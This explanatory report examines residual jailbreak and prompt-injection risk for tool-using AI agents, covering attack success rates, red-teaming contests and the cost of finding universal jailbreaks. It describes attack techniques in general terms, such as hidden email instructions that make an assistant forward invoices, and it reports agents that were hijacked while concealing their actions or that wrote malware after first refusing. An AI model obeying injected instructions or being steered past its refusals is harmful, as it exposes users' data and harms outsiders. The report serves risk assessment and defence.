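# Residual Jailbreak Risk and Acceptable Risk Thresholds for Tool-Using AI Agents

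## What changes when a jailbroken model has tools

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text in reply. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and add further safeguards to block what the training lets through. A jailbreak is an input that bypasses these safeguards. Better safeguards make jailbreaks harder to find, but attackers still find them. Residual risk is the harm that remains likely after every safeguard is in place.

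When a model can only write, the harm from a jailbreak depends on what a person then does with the text. Developers now connect models to mailboxes, browsers and command lines, so a model's output can trigger actions directly. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) explains that once a model can modify files or run code, an ordinary error that would have produced a wrong sentence causes a concrete failure instead. The same is true of a successful attack. Anyone who deploys such a system has to know both how often attacks succeed and what the system can do when one does.

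### How an agent works

A language model receives text, called the prompt, and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It adds that token to the text and predicts again. In a typical assistant, the prompt joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any documents the request concerns into one text.

A tool is any function that lets a model read or change something outside itself. The developer lists the available tools in the prompt. When a tool would help, the model writes a short text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs. Software outside the model then reads this text, runs the function and adds the result to the prompt. An agent is a model that works in a loop of such calls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a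 model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function that the model selected) and feeds the result into the next prompt.

Suppose an assistant can read its user's mail, search the web and send messages. The user asks it to find out when a supplier expects her on Thursday, look up a train and tell the supplier when she will arrive. On the first pass, the model outputs a call to the mail tool with the supplier's name, and the software returns three emails. On the second pass, those emails are part of the prompt, and the model outputs a web search for the timetable. On the third, it outputs a call to the send tool with a message to the supplier. On the fourth, it replies to the user without calling a tool, which ends the loop. By then, much of the prompt comes from people who emailed the user and from a website, rather than from the developer or the user.

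*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) divides the full agent loop into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip some of these, and the mail assistant mostly repeats action selection, execution and observation.

Arunkumar and colleagues put the loop into mathematical form, which makes it easier to see how far a stranger's text can travel. At step *t* the agent's memory is

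Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

where Oₜ is the new observation, Zₜ₋₁ the previous reasoning, Eₜ₋₁ the feedback from the last action, and μ the rule that combines them. The model draws its next plan from Mₜ and Oₜ, and its next action from that plan and Mₜ. An email that enters as an observation at one step can therefore influence every later action, unless μ happens to discard it.

The agent's permissions are the actions that the surrounding software will carry out when the model's output calls for them. An assistant usually borrows these from its user. She signs in to her mailbox once, and from then on the software acts under her account, so the supplier sees a message from her. How much the agent may do before she approves it is a separate setting. Shahriar and colleagues distinguish four levels:

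- At level 0 the system only recommends.
- At level 1 it assists a human operator.
- At level 2 it carries out parts of a workflow alone but needs approval at critical points.
- At level 3 it plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

The same model can run at level 1 in one product and level 3 in another. The people who configure the system grant the authority, and they can withhold it even from a very capable model.

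### Jailbreak and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the people harmed are mostly outsiders. Suppose a fraudster with an account on the mail assistant asks for a hundred personal messages that would trick pensioners into revealing their bank passwords. The model refuses, so he tries techniques like those NIST catalogues: role-play as an unscrupulous persona, an encoding that the model can read but its safety training did not cover, or a conversation that starts innocently and gradually approaches the request. If one of these works on a plain chatbot, he gets a hundred drafts but still has to find his victims. The mail assistant can also search for their addresses and send the messages. Sometimes the victim is the company that runs the agent, since, as NIST points out, a user can also manipulate tool calls to reach the systems behind the agent and run his own database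 queries.

A prompt injection comes from a third party, who hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the user is often the victim. The attacker doesn't need an account, only control of something that will end up in the prompt, such as a web page, a document or an email. One of the supplier's three emails might contain, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to forward the user's recent invoices to an outside address. On the next pass, the prompt includes that instruction along with the user's request, and the model may output the call that sends the invoices. An agent that follows an attacker's injected instructions is called hijacked. NIST observes that a hijacked agent may do the attacker's task instead of the user's or in addition to it. In the second case, the user gets the train time she asked for and sees no sign that anything went wrong. Researchers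 have also described injections that spread, such as an email that causes the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the contact list.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into the fields of a web form and the database executes them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a query is command and which part is data. Language models have no equivalent division, because everything in the prompt feeds the same prediction of the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that somebody without them can induce it to use. He accepts that developers can make attacks harder by training a model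 to prioritise some parts of the prompt or by tagging the untrusted parts, but he doubts that this will ever close the gap as parameterised queries did. In a 2026 note, the programmer Simon Willison reports supporting research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models could not dependably tell their own privileged text from untrusted input, even when both were tagged.

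Injections are also difficult to handle because the request can look normal. Unlike the fraudster's request, which is harmful on its face, an injected request to forward three invoices is one the user might make herself, so training a model to refuse dangerous topics does not prepare it to refuse this one. The request is harmful because of who wrote it, which the wording may not reveal.

Writers disagree on the terms. Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and faulted a NIST taxonomy for filing jailbreaks under prompt injection. The taxonomy's 2025 edition classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", but keeps the label "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by users. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey titled *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, separate the attacker's route from his aim. They count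 an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, and leave out injections that merely redirect an authorised task. By that rule, the theft of the invoices is a jailbreak only if the assistant has a policy against sending financial documents to strangers. This makes sense for a survey that has to decide which papers to include, but it is less useful to a deployer, whose customer loses her invoices either way. From here on, "jailbreak" means an attack by the user and "prompt injection" means an attack by a third party. Both add to the residual risk.

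Some agents do harm without an attacker, such as when an assistant misreads a request and deletes a folder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) therefore defines malfunction and misalignment separately from malicious use. A test for one kind of harm is a poor guide to the other, because an attacker searches for an input that makes the agent fail and then repeats it, while an agent that oversteps unprompted does so only as often as ordinary use triggers it.

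### Safeguards and what they leave over

Developers and deployers rely on five main kinds of safeguard. Refusal training teaches the model to decline forbidden requests and, in newer versions, to give the developer's instructions priority over text from elsewhere. Classifiers are separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. In monitoring, staff or software check logs of prompts and tool calls for signs of an attack, then ban the account or fix the weakness. Access limits, such as identity checks and query caps, restrict who can use the model and how much. Permissions restrict what the agent can do regardless of what the model outputs. For example, if the software sends email only to the user's existing contacts, no prompt injection can make it send invoices to an unknown address.

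These safeguards do not protect equally against both attacks. Identity checks may deter the fraudster, but they do not stop someone who sends a poisoned email and never logs in. Refusal training can also fail in agents. Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers and concluded that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over once the model has tools, memory and autonomy. Those papers mostly report experiments, so they show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs in deployed products.

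Where a safeguard sits in the loop also matters. Mia and colleagues ran nine jailbreak attacks against two models under a range of defences, and examined the planning, memory and tool calls as well as the final answer. A defence could filter out the unsafe answer while the earlier steps remained compromised. Both models (Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) are far smaller than those behind the leading commercial assistants, so the size of the effect may well differ in the larger models. However, the mechanism does not depend on model size. The mail assistant sends its message on the third pass, so a filter that checks only the reply on the fourth cannot stop it.

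The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that prompt injections succeeded less often as training methods improved, and that developers increasingly combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. But NIST judged in 2025 that the available mitigations do not fully protect against all techniques, and measured failure rates are still high enough to require planning for failure.

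Risk managers in other fields have long had to plan for residual risk, which NIST's general security glossary defines as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". The International Organization for Standardization, whose wording BCMpedia's *Residual Risk* reproduces, defines it as the risk remaining after "risk treatment" and adds that it can include unidentified risk. This matters for language models because testers can count only the attacks they thought to try, and NIST warns that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit.

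Bengio and colleagues use a definition of risk that combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a safeguard's failure rate is only one ingredient of residual risk. Suppose that one injection in a hundred gets through on two assistants that run the same model. The first can only search the web and summarise what it finds, so a successful injection leaves its user with a misleading summary. The second is the mail assistant, where a successful injection can expose the user's private correspondence and spread the attack to her contacts. Its residual risk is higher despite the identical failure rate. Risk also depends on how many attacks an assistant meets. A mail assistant that opens mail from the general public would carry more risk than an identical one that opens mail only from colleagues, because it would meet many more attacks. Customers therefore cannot work out their risk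 if a company publishes only a failure rate.

NIST suggests that designers assume a model exposed to malicious actors can and will produce malicious output. David C gives similar advice, and adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model. Most deployers will want something between not using a model and giving an email assistant full access to the mailbox. They could let the assistant read but not send, send only after the user has approved the text, or act freely as long as it has read nothing from a stranger. Each option gives up some usefulness to reduce risk, and deployers need to decide what to let the agent do given that some attacks succeed.

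## Attack success rate: how often an agent's safeguards fail

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past a system's safeguards. If *s* of *n* attacks on an agent succeed, the rate is *s*/*n*. A published rate means little unless the reader also knows how many attempts the attackers had, whether they could revise an attack after it failed, which situations the testers chose, and who decided whether an attack had worked.

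### Current figures

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public record of safety tests. One of its 17 tests measures prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, gives the best result as 2.3%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5% and Anthropic's Claude models close behind. The worst was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

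iAfrica describes these as hijacks "within 15 attacks", and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes them as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. On either wording, 2.3% is the chance that at least one attack in a batch of 15 works. Other numbers on the same site have a different basis. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with biological weapons, which is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. A reader who set Argon's 2.3% beside Astra's 2.9% might think the two safeguards about equally strong, but Argon's attackers had fifteen tries and Astra's had one.

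Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control over the findings. It also tests models privately for the companies it ranks, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last on injection, so that result shows no sign of favouritism.

Developers also publish their own figures in system cards, the documents that describe how a new model did in testing. Anthropic ran a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports an attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15 attempts. The table shows Anthropic's comparison alongside the tracker's results.

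| Model | Hijacked within 15 attempts | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Tracker, December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Tracker, December 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Tracker, December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Tracker, December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic, August 2026 |
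| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic, August 2026 |

The two sets may not be comparable, because the tracker uses version 2.0 of Gray Swan's injection benchmark and Anthropic may have used an earlier version. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is harder to hijack than Argon.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in a browser, where attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time with the model's reasoning mode on. When Anthropic switched on further safeguards, which check what the model reads and review risky actions before they run, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. This result sets an upper limit on the rate but doesn't show that it is zero. Publishing both rates is useful because a low rate for a defended system can mislead. As Mia and colleagues argue, the model might have resisted most of the attacks without the defence.

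OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 97.13% against instructions in outside content and 99.99% against direct ones. That implies failure rates of about 2.9% and 0.01%, but without the number of attempts, readers cannot tell whether 2.9% is better or worse than Argon's 2.3%. The technology news site VentureBeat found the same omission when it compared the system cards of spring 2026. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, for known attacks on the model's links to outside services. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi calls that model's resistance to injection world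 class but complains that he often could not tell what the scores in Google's 217-page safety report meant.

### What repeated attempts do to the rate

An attacker who can send one poisoned email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

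Argon's 2.3% within 15 attempts then corresponds to *p* = 1 − 0.977^(1/15), or about 0.16% per attempt. Within 150 attempts the chance would be 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%. The same calculation gives Nemotron about 17% per attempt. Nemotron's per-attempt rate is about 110 times Argon's, while its published rate is only about 40 times Argon's, because Nemotron's published rate is already close to 100% and can't rise much further.

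The failures might instead all come from a few scenarios. If an agent always obeys injected instructions in 2.3% of scenarios and never does so in the rest, its attack success rate is 2.3% whether the attacker tries once, 15 times or 150 times. Repeating the attack in the same scenario doesn't help the attacker, who has to find one of the weak scenarios. Cutting off a sender after a few suspicious messages helps a lot when every attempt has the same small chance of success, but when the failures are limited to particular scenarios, the deployer should find those and stop using the agent in them.

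Success rates at several attempt counts can show which pattern is closer to the truth. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on a Gray Swan benchmark at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The third column below shows the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate. The fourth assumes that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%.

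| Attempts | Reported | If attempts are independent | If 37% of scenarios never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The assumption that attempts are independent fits the figures fairly well up to ten attempts, but badly at a hundred. The mixed pattern fits all three figures, so persistence probably helped attackers considerably against Opus 4.5 until they had broken the breakable scenarios, and very little after that. Three figures are too few to confirm this, and a scenario that fails once in ten thousand attempts would look the same in this test as one that never fails. The Opus 5 results also suggest a mixed pattern. If attempts were independent, a 0.2% success rate per attempt would give about 3% within 15 attempts, but Anthropic reported 2.0%. Rounding accounts for part of that gap.

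For Argon, this means the chance of a successful attack within 150 attempts is at most 21%, provided the attacker keeps using the same kind of attacks. Differences between scenarios can only lower that figure towards 2.3%, but an attacker who learns from failed attempts can raise it above 21%.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Most benchmarks are static, meaning testers run the same attacks against every model. This makes models easy to compare, but a developer can train a model to resist those attacks, or very similar ones, and leave it vulnerable to others. In an adaptive test, attackers study the defence and revise their attacks until one works.

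In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They broke all twelve, most of them more than 90% of the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, similarly concluded from its early experiments on agent hijacking that a new system may withstand every known attack and still have weaknesses that fresh red teaming (testing by people who play the attacker) reveals.

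Public competitions are the largest adaptive tests of agents so far. In 2025 Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic deployment scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injection attacks, and more than 60,000 of them, or about 3.3%, led an agent to break its policy, for example by accessing unauthorised data or making an illicit payment. Yet Gray Swan reported that participants had made every model perform every forbidden behaviour many times, and that nearly all the agents broke policy on most behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. This is consistent with the 3.3% rate, at which a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. In a talk on the contest, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou gave a similar rate of one violation in every 25 chats, although he put the number of agents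 at 50.

In a second competition, whose results came out in March 2026, attackers had the harder task of hijacking an agent without the user noticing. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes against 13 leading models. They made more than 240,000 attempts, of which over 8,000 succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) counts 272,000 attacks and also reports that every model was compromised. CAISI, which took part along with the UK institute and several AI companies, values such contests because they show how well systems resist people trying to invent new attacks.

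Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents. In a contest that ran from November 16 to 27, break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Alongside these results, Gray Swan lists 5.7 million attempts, counting each message to a model as one, and 157,308 breaks, or 2.8%. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 achieved a break. An average across all participants is therefore a poor measure of what the best attackers can do, because it combines attempts by people who had found a reliable technique with attempts by the roughly three-quarters who never achieved a break.

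Gray Swan also builds static benchmarks from the attacks that succeed in its competitions, and keeps the items private so that they do not end up in training data. These benchmarks test new models with attacks that people devised against older ones. Zou estimated that between 15% and 50% of attacks transfer from one model to another, so at least half fail on the new target. Someone working directly on that target would drop the failed attacks and write others. The tracker's 2.3% is therefore better evidence about an attacker who reuses known techniques than about one who spends a month on Argon.

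How well an attacker can adapt depends partly on whether he sees the agent's responses. A user trying to jailbreak a model sees each refusal and can adjust his next message. Conley and Chang (2026), of Cisco, tested 15 proprietary models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and the two methods ranked the models differently. A company that chose a model by its single-prompt ranking could therefore pick one that does worse against multi-turn attacks. Someone who hides instructions in an email usually gets no such feedback, since he may never learn what the recipient's assistant did with them. However, if the assistant is a commercial product, he can open his own account and test the attack there first.

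### Which scenarios, and who decides that an attack worked

On a test called LivePI, attack success rates varied widely with the channel that carried the malicious instructions. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)*, a table on a site that collects benchmark results, lists rates for instructions sent by email of 2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6% for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex. When the instructions arrived in a group chat, all five models failed every time, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. The samples are small, at 50 and 15 cases, but that alone is very unlikely to explain a difference between 2% and 100%. A tester who averaged the two channels could get almost any rate by changing the share of cases from each.

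The 2025 competition showed a milder version of the same effect. A Towards AI article gives success rates of 17.1% for attempts to extract confidential information, 15.9% for prohibited actions, 8.9% for prohibited information and 7.0% for attempts to give the agent conflicting objectives. All four are well above the 3.3% calculated from the contest's totals, so the two accounts must count attempts differently.

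CAISI recommends looking at success rates for each task as well as the average. The deployer of a mail assistant needs the rates for email and for the actions the assistant can take, and an overall score that includes coding and web browsing may be much higher or lower. Companies that sell security products also have reason to choose hard scenarios. PromptArmor claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark to have recorded successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The 2.5% success rate that reporters took from Gray Swan's tracker contradicts this claim.

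The measured rate also depends on what counts as success, so it can change even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. In one Gray Swan contest, a panel of judges assessed each submission, and an attack had to work in all of several test cases to count. Gray Swan reported that about 7% of submissions met that standard. The share would have been higher if one successful run had been enough. The March 2026 competition's requirement that attacks be concealed from the user had a similar effect, because it excluded attacks in which the agent did the damage but mentioned it in its reply.

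Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, measured how large this effect can be. They built a benchmark called JAWS-Bench, in which a user asks a coding agent for malicious software. A coding agent can write files and run programs, so the researchers could check whether the software worked as well as whether the agent agreed to write it. They judged each result in four stages:

- whether the agent complied;
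- whether what it produced was harmful;
- whether the code was free of syntax errors;
- whether the program ran to completion in an isolated environment.

A language model judged the first two stages. Its judgments differed from those of human reviewers in three of 100 sampled results, all of them borderline.

When agents started from an empty folder, they complied with 61% of requests on average, produced something harmful in 58%, and produced a harmful program that ran in 27%. When they started from a single unfinished malicious file, they produced something harmful in 71% of requests but a harmful program that ran in only 4%, partly because they had trouble inserting their code in the right place. The attack success rate in the second experiment is therefore 71% or 4%, depending on whether the code has to run. The lower figure is closer to the immediate danger from someone who cannot program,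 but a competent attacker could repair some of the broken code by hand. The test checked only that a program finished without an error, so it doesn't show that the programs that ran would damage a victim.

### Whether tools raise the rate

The success rate of jailbreaks against an agent can be compared with the rate against the model alone, because a user can make the same forbidden request to both. Prompt injection has no such baseline, because a third party cannot insert instructions into a chatbot that reads only what its user types.

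Saha and colleagues made that comparison with seven models and explicitly malicious requests. They first gave the requests to each model directly, then to the same model inside OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

| Model | Attack success, model alone | Attack success, as a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 15.0% |
| o1 | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.3% | 26.3% |
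| Mistral Large | 32.4% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.0% | 72.5% |

The rate rose for six of the seven models. Saha and colleagues report a 1.6-fold increase, which is the average of the seven individual ratios. The average rate rose from about 31% to about 45%, a factor of 1.4. GPT-4.1 was the exception because it often stopped to ask a question, not because it refused more often as an agent. It agreed to about 35% of the requests, but the experiment was fully automated, so when it asked a question, nobody answered and no files changed. Its rate might well have been higher if a person had been there to answer.

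The other models may have done worse because they had to refuse repeatedly as agents but only once as bare models. In the logs, a model typically refused at first, as it would have done in a chat. OpenHands then sent it a scripted message telling it to continue, and over the following steps the model planned, recast the task as an educational example and filled in the code. Some of the increase may therefore come from the extra turns, and the tools may contribute little. Testing this would require sending the bare model the same follow-up messages. If the extra turns are to blame, software that ends the loop at the first refusal would remove much of the added risk without taking away any tools.

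The attack success rate also depends on the agent software. On the same explicit requests, GPT-4.1's rate was 15.0% in OpenHands and 28.8% in SWE-Agent, another framework. The SWE-Agent rate is close to the model's 34.1% without any agent, so a single ratio comparing tools with no tools would be misleading even for this one model.

The contents of the agent's workspace affected the attack success rate more than the wrapper did. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 32% of the time with an empty folder, counting both explicit and more indirectly worded requests. The rate was 88% when the folder already held an unfinished malicious file and 91% when it held a whole unfinished project. The researchers think the models treated the job as ordinary code completion. Agents that do other kinds of work from files could have a similar weakness, but JAWS-Bench covers only code.

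These results come from seven models that are old by the standards of late 2026 and include none of the leading systems on Gray Swan's tracker. The researchers ran each request once, so they could not measure how the rate grows with repeated attempts. The comparison with bare models left out the indirectly worded requests, which were much more effective against the agents (49% against GPT-4.1, compared with 15% for the explicit ones). Multiplying a current model's jailbreak rate by 1.6 would therefore not reliably give its rate with tools. The experiment still gives deployers good reason to test the agent as they will run it, rather than rely on a rate measured in a chat window.

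Saha and colleagues also tested a simple defence, an instruction telling the agent to check the request and the workspace for possible harm before doing anything else. On the unfinished projects, it reduced compliance by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models tested and hardly changed it for Qwen3-235B. They reused the earlier requests without rewriting them to get around the instruction, so an attacker who knew about it might reverse some of the improvement.

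## The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

An attack success rate counts every success equally, but for a user who wants sustained help with something forbidden, one technique that keeps working is more useful than many that each worked once. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to comply with most of the forbidden requests in a domain, such as hacking or biological weapons.

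Suppose testers try 100 techniques on 100 forbidden requests against two models. On model A, each technique works on one request, a different one each time. On model B, 99 techniques never work and one works on every request. Both models have an attack success rate of 1%, but an attacker who wants all 100 answers has to find 100 techniques for model A and only one for model B. For prompt injection, where one success, such as a forwarded invoice, may be enough, the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts remains a good measure.

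Tools make a reusable jailbreak technique more valuable. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that serious help with a cyberattack takes an agent dozens to hundreds of turns, so the company concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work on one task. It also says that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially. Whether it does depends on what happens after a refusal. If a technique works on 75% of turns and one refusal ends the operation, the chance of getting through 50 turns is 0.75⁵⁰, or less than one in a million. If the attacker can retry, the 50 turns take about 67 attempts on average, and the effort rises only in proportion to the length of the task.

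OpenAI thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make finding one take attackers considerable time and effort. Testers have tried to measure that effort in hours and dollars.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own red team, which usually works with the developer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested. Under these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have.

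AISI compared the effort needed to jailbreak two systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. On the older system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the newer one, the team had to invent a technique and needed over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of safeguards that several companies had added, and expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

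In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. Developers had put most of their effort into biology, and the protection did not carry over to other domains. Times also varied by provider, from 30 minutes to five hours for recent models. Open-weight models were the least secure, because an attacker can remove the refusal training and turn off any classifiers, and the developer can't patch a copy that someone else is running.

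A more capable model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. AISI measured models' robustness using attacks from its public competition with Gray Swan, and found that their scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A company that upgrades its agent to a more capable model therefore can't assume that the safeguards are better too.

*GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, published by The Decoder, reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including scenarios in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. Six hours is much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology a few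 months earlier. Developers may have extended their stronger protections to hacking, but this is only a guess because the two figures come from different tests.

Results for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were similar. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbroken model could still carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI reported.

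### FAR.AI's search

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured the effort of finding a universal jailbreak in dollars. They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Of the 67, 23 embed the forbidden request in another task, 21 add supporting material such as a persona, 17 change the form of the text, for example by encoding it, and six are scripted follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built 500 more by hand.

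They tested these on 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whoever asked, and outside specialists reviewed them. The other half were openly malicious. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each combination had to pass three stages in a domain:

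- success on at least 4 of 8 requests;
- success on at least half of 24 new requests;
- success on at least 75% of all 72 requests, which made it a universal jailbreak for that domain.

The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
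| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (over $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (over $14,200) |

Expertise helped a great deal against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks, so someone who knows the field could expect to succeed on the first or second try. The expert did not tailor his combinations to any model. His attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, which suggests that he exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

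Newer versions did not resist universal jailbreaks better in every domain. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, and filtering is one likely reason. When the researchers sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of them before the model produced an answer, and Grok's blocked more than 80%. Neither service blocked any of the cyber requests sent without a jailbreak. This matches AISI's finding that biology is the best-defended domain.

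The scoring may also have hidden some successes. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if three automated judges agreed that it complied with the request, addressed it and contained enough of the harmful content. The team checked 600 answers by hand and found that the judges had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. At that rate, a technique that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% cut-off. The miss rate in the main experiment may have been lower, since the checked sample was not representative and ten combinations did pass for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the counts in the table are more likely to be too low than too high.

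Two other limits of the study matter for agents. Timm and colleagues sent requests through a plain chat interface, so they did not test whether a jailbreak still works when a model uses tools, which AISI did test with GPT-5.5. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks made models less competent, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

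### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages: the researchers divided what they spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. A real attacker needs only one, so they also modelled someone who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. His expected cost is roughly

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

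The modelled cost is higher because the model treats near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery, and because the attacker confirms each promising combination on about a hundred requests before relying on it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the study, gives an average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. The modelled attacker would pay $206 in the same domain, or $954 if he skipped the cheap first screening. The safeguards are the same in all three cases, so the absolute figures depend heavily on the method. The ranking is more reliable, because Grok 4.5 stayed the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest under every setting the researchers tried.

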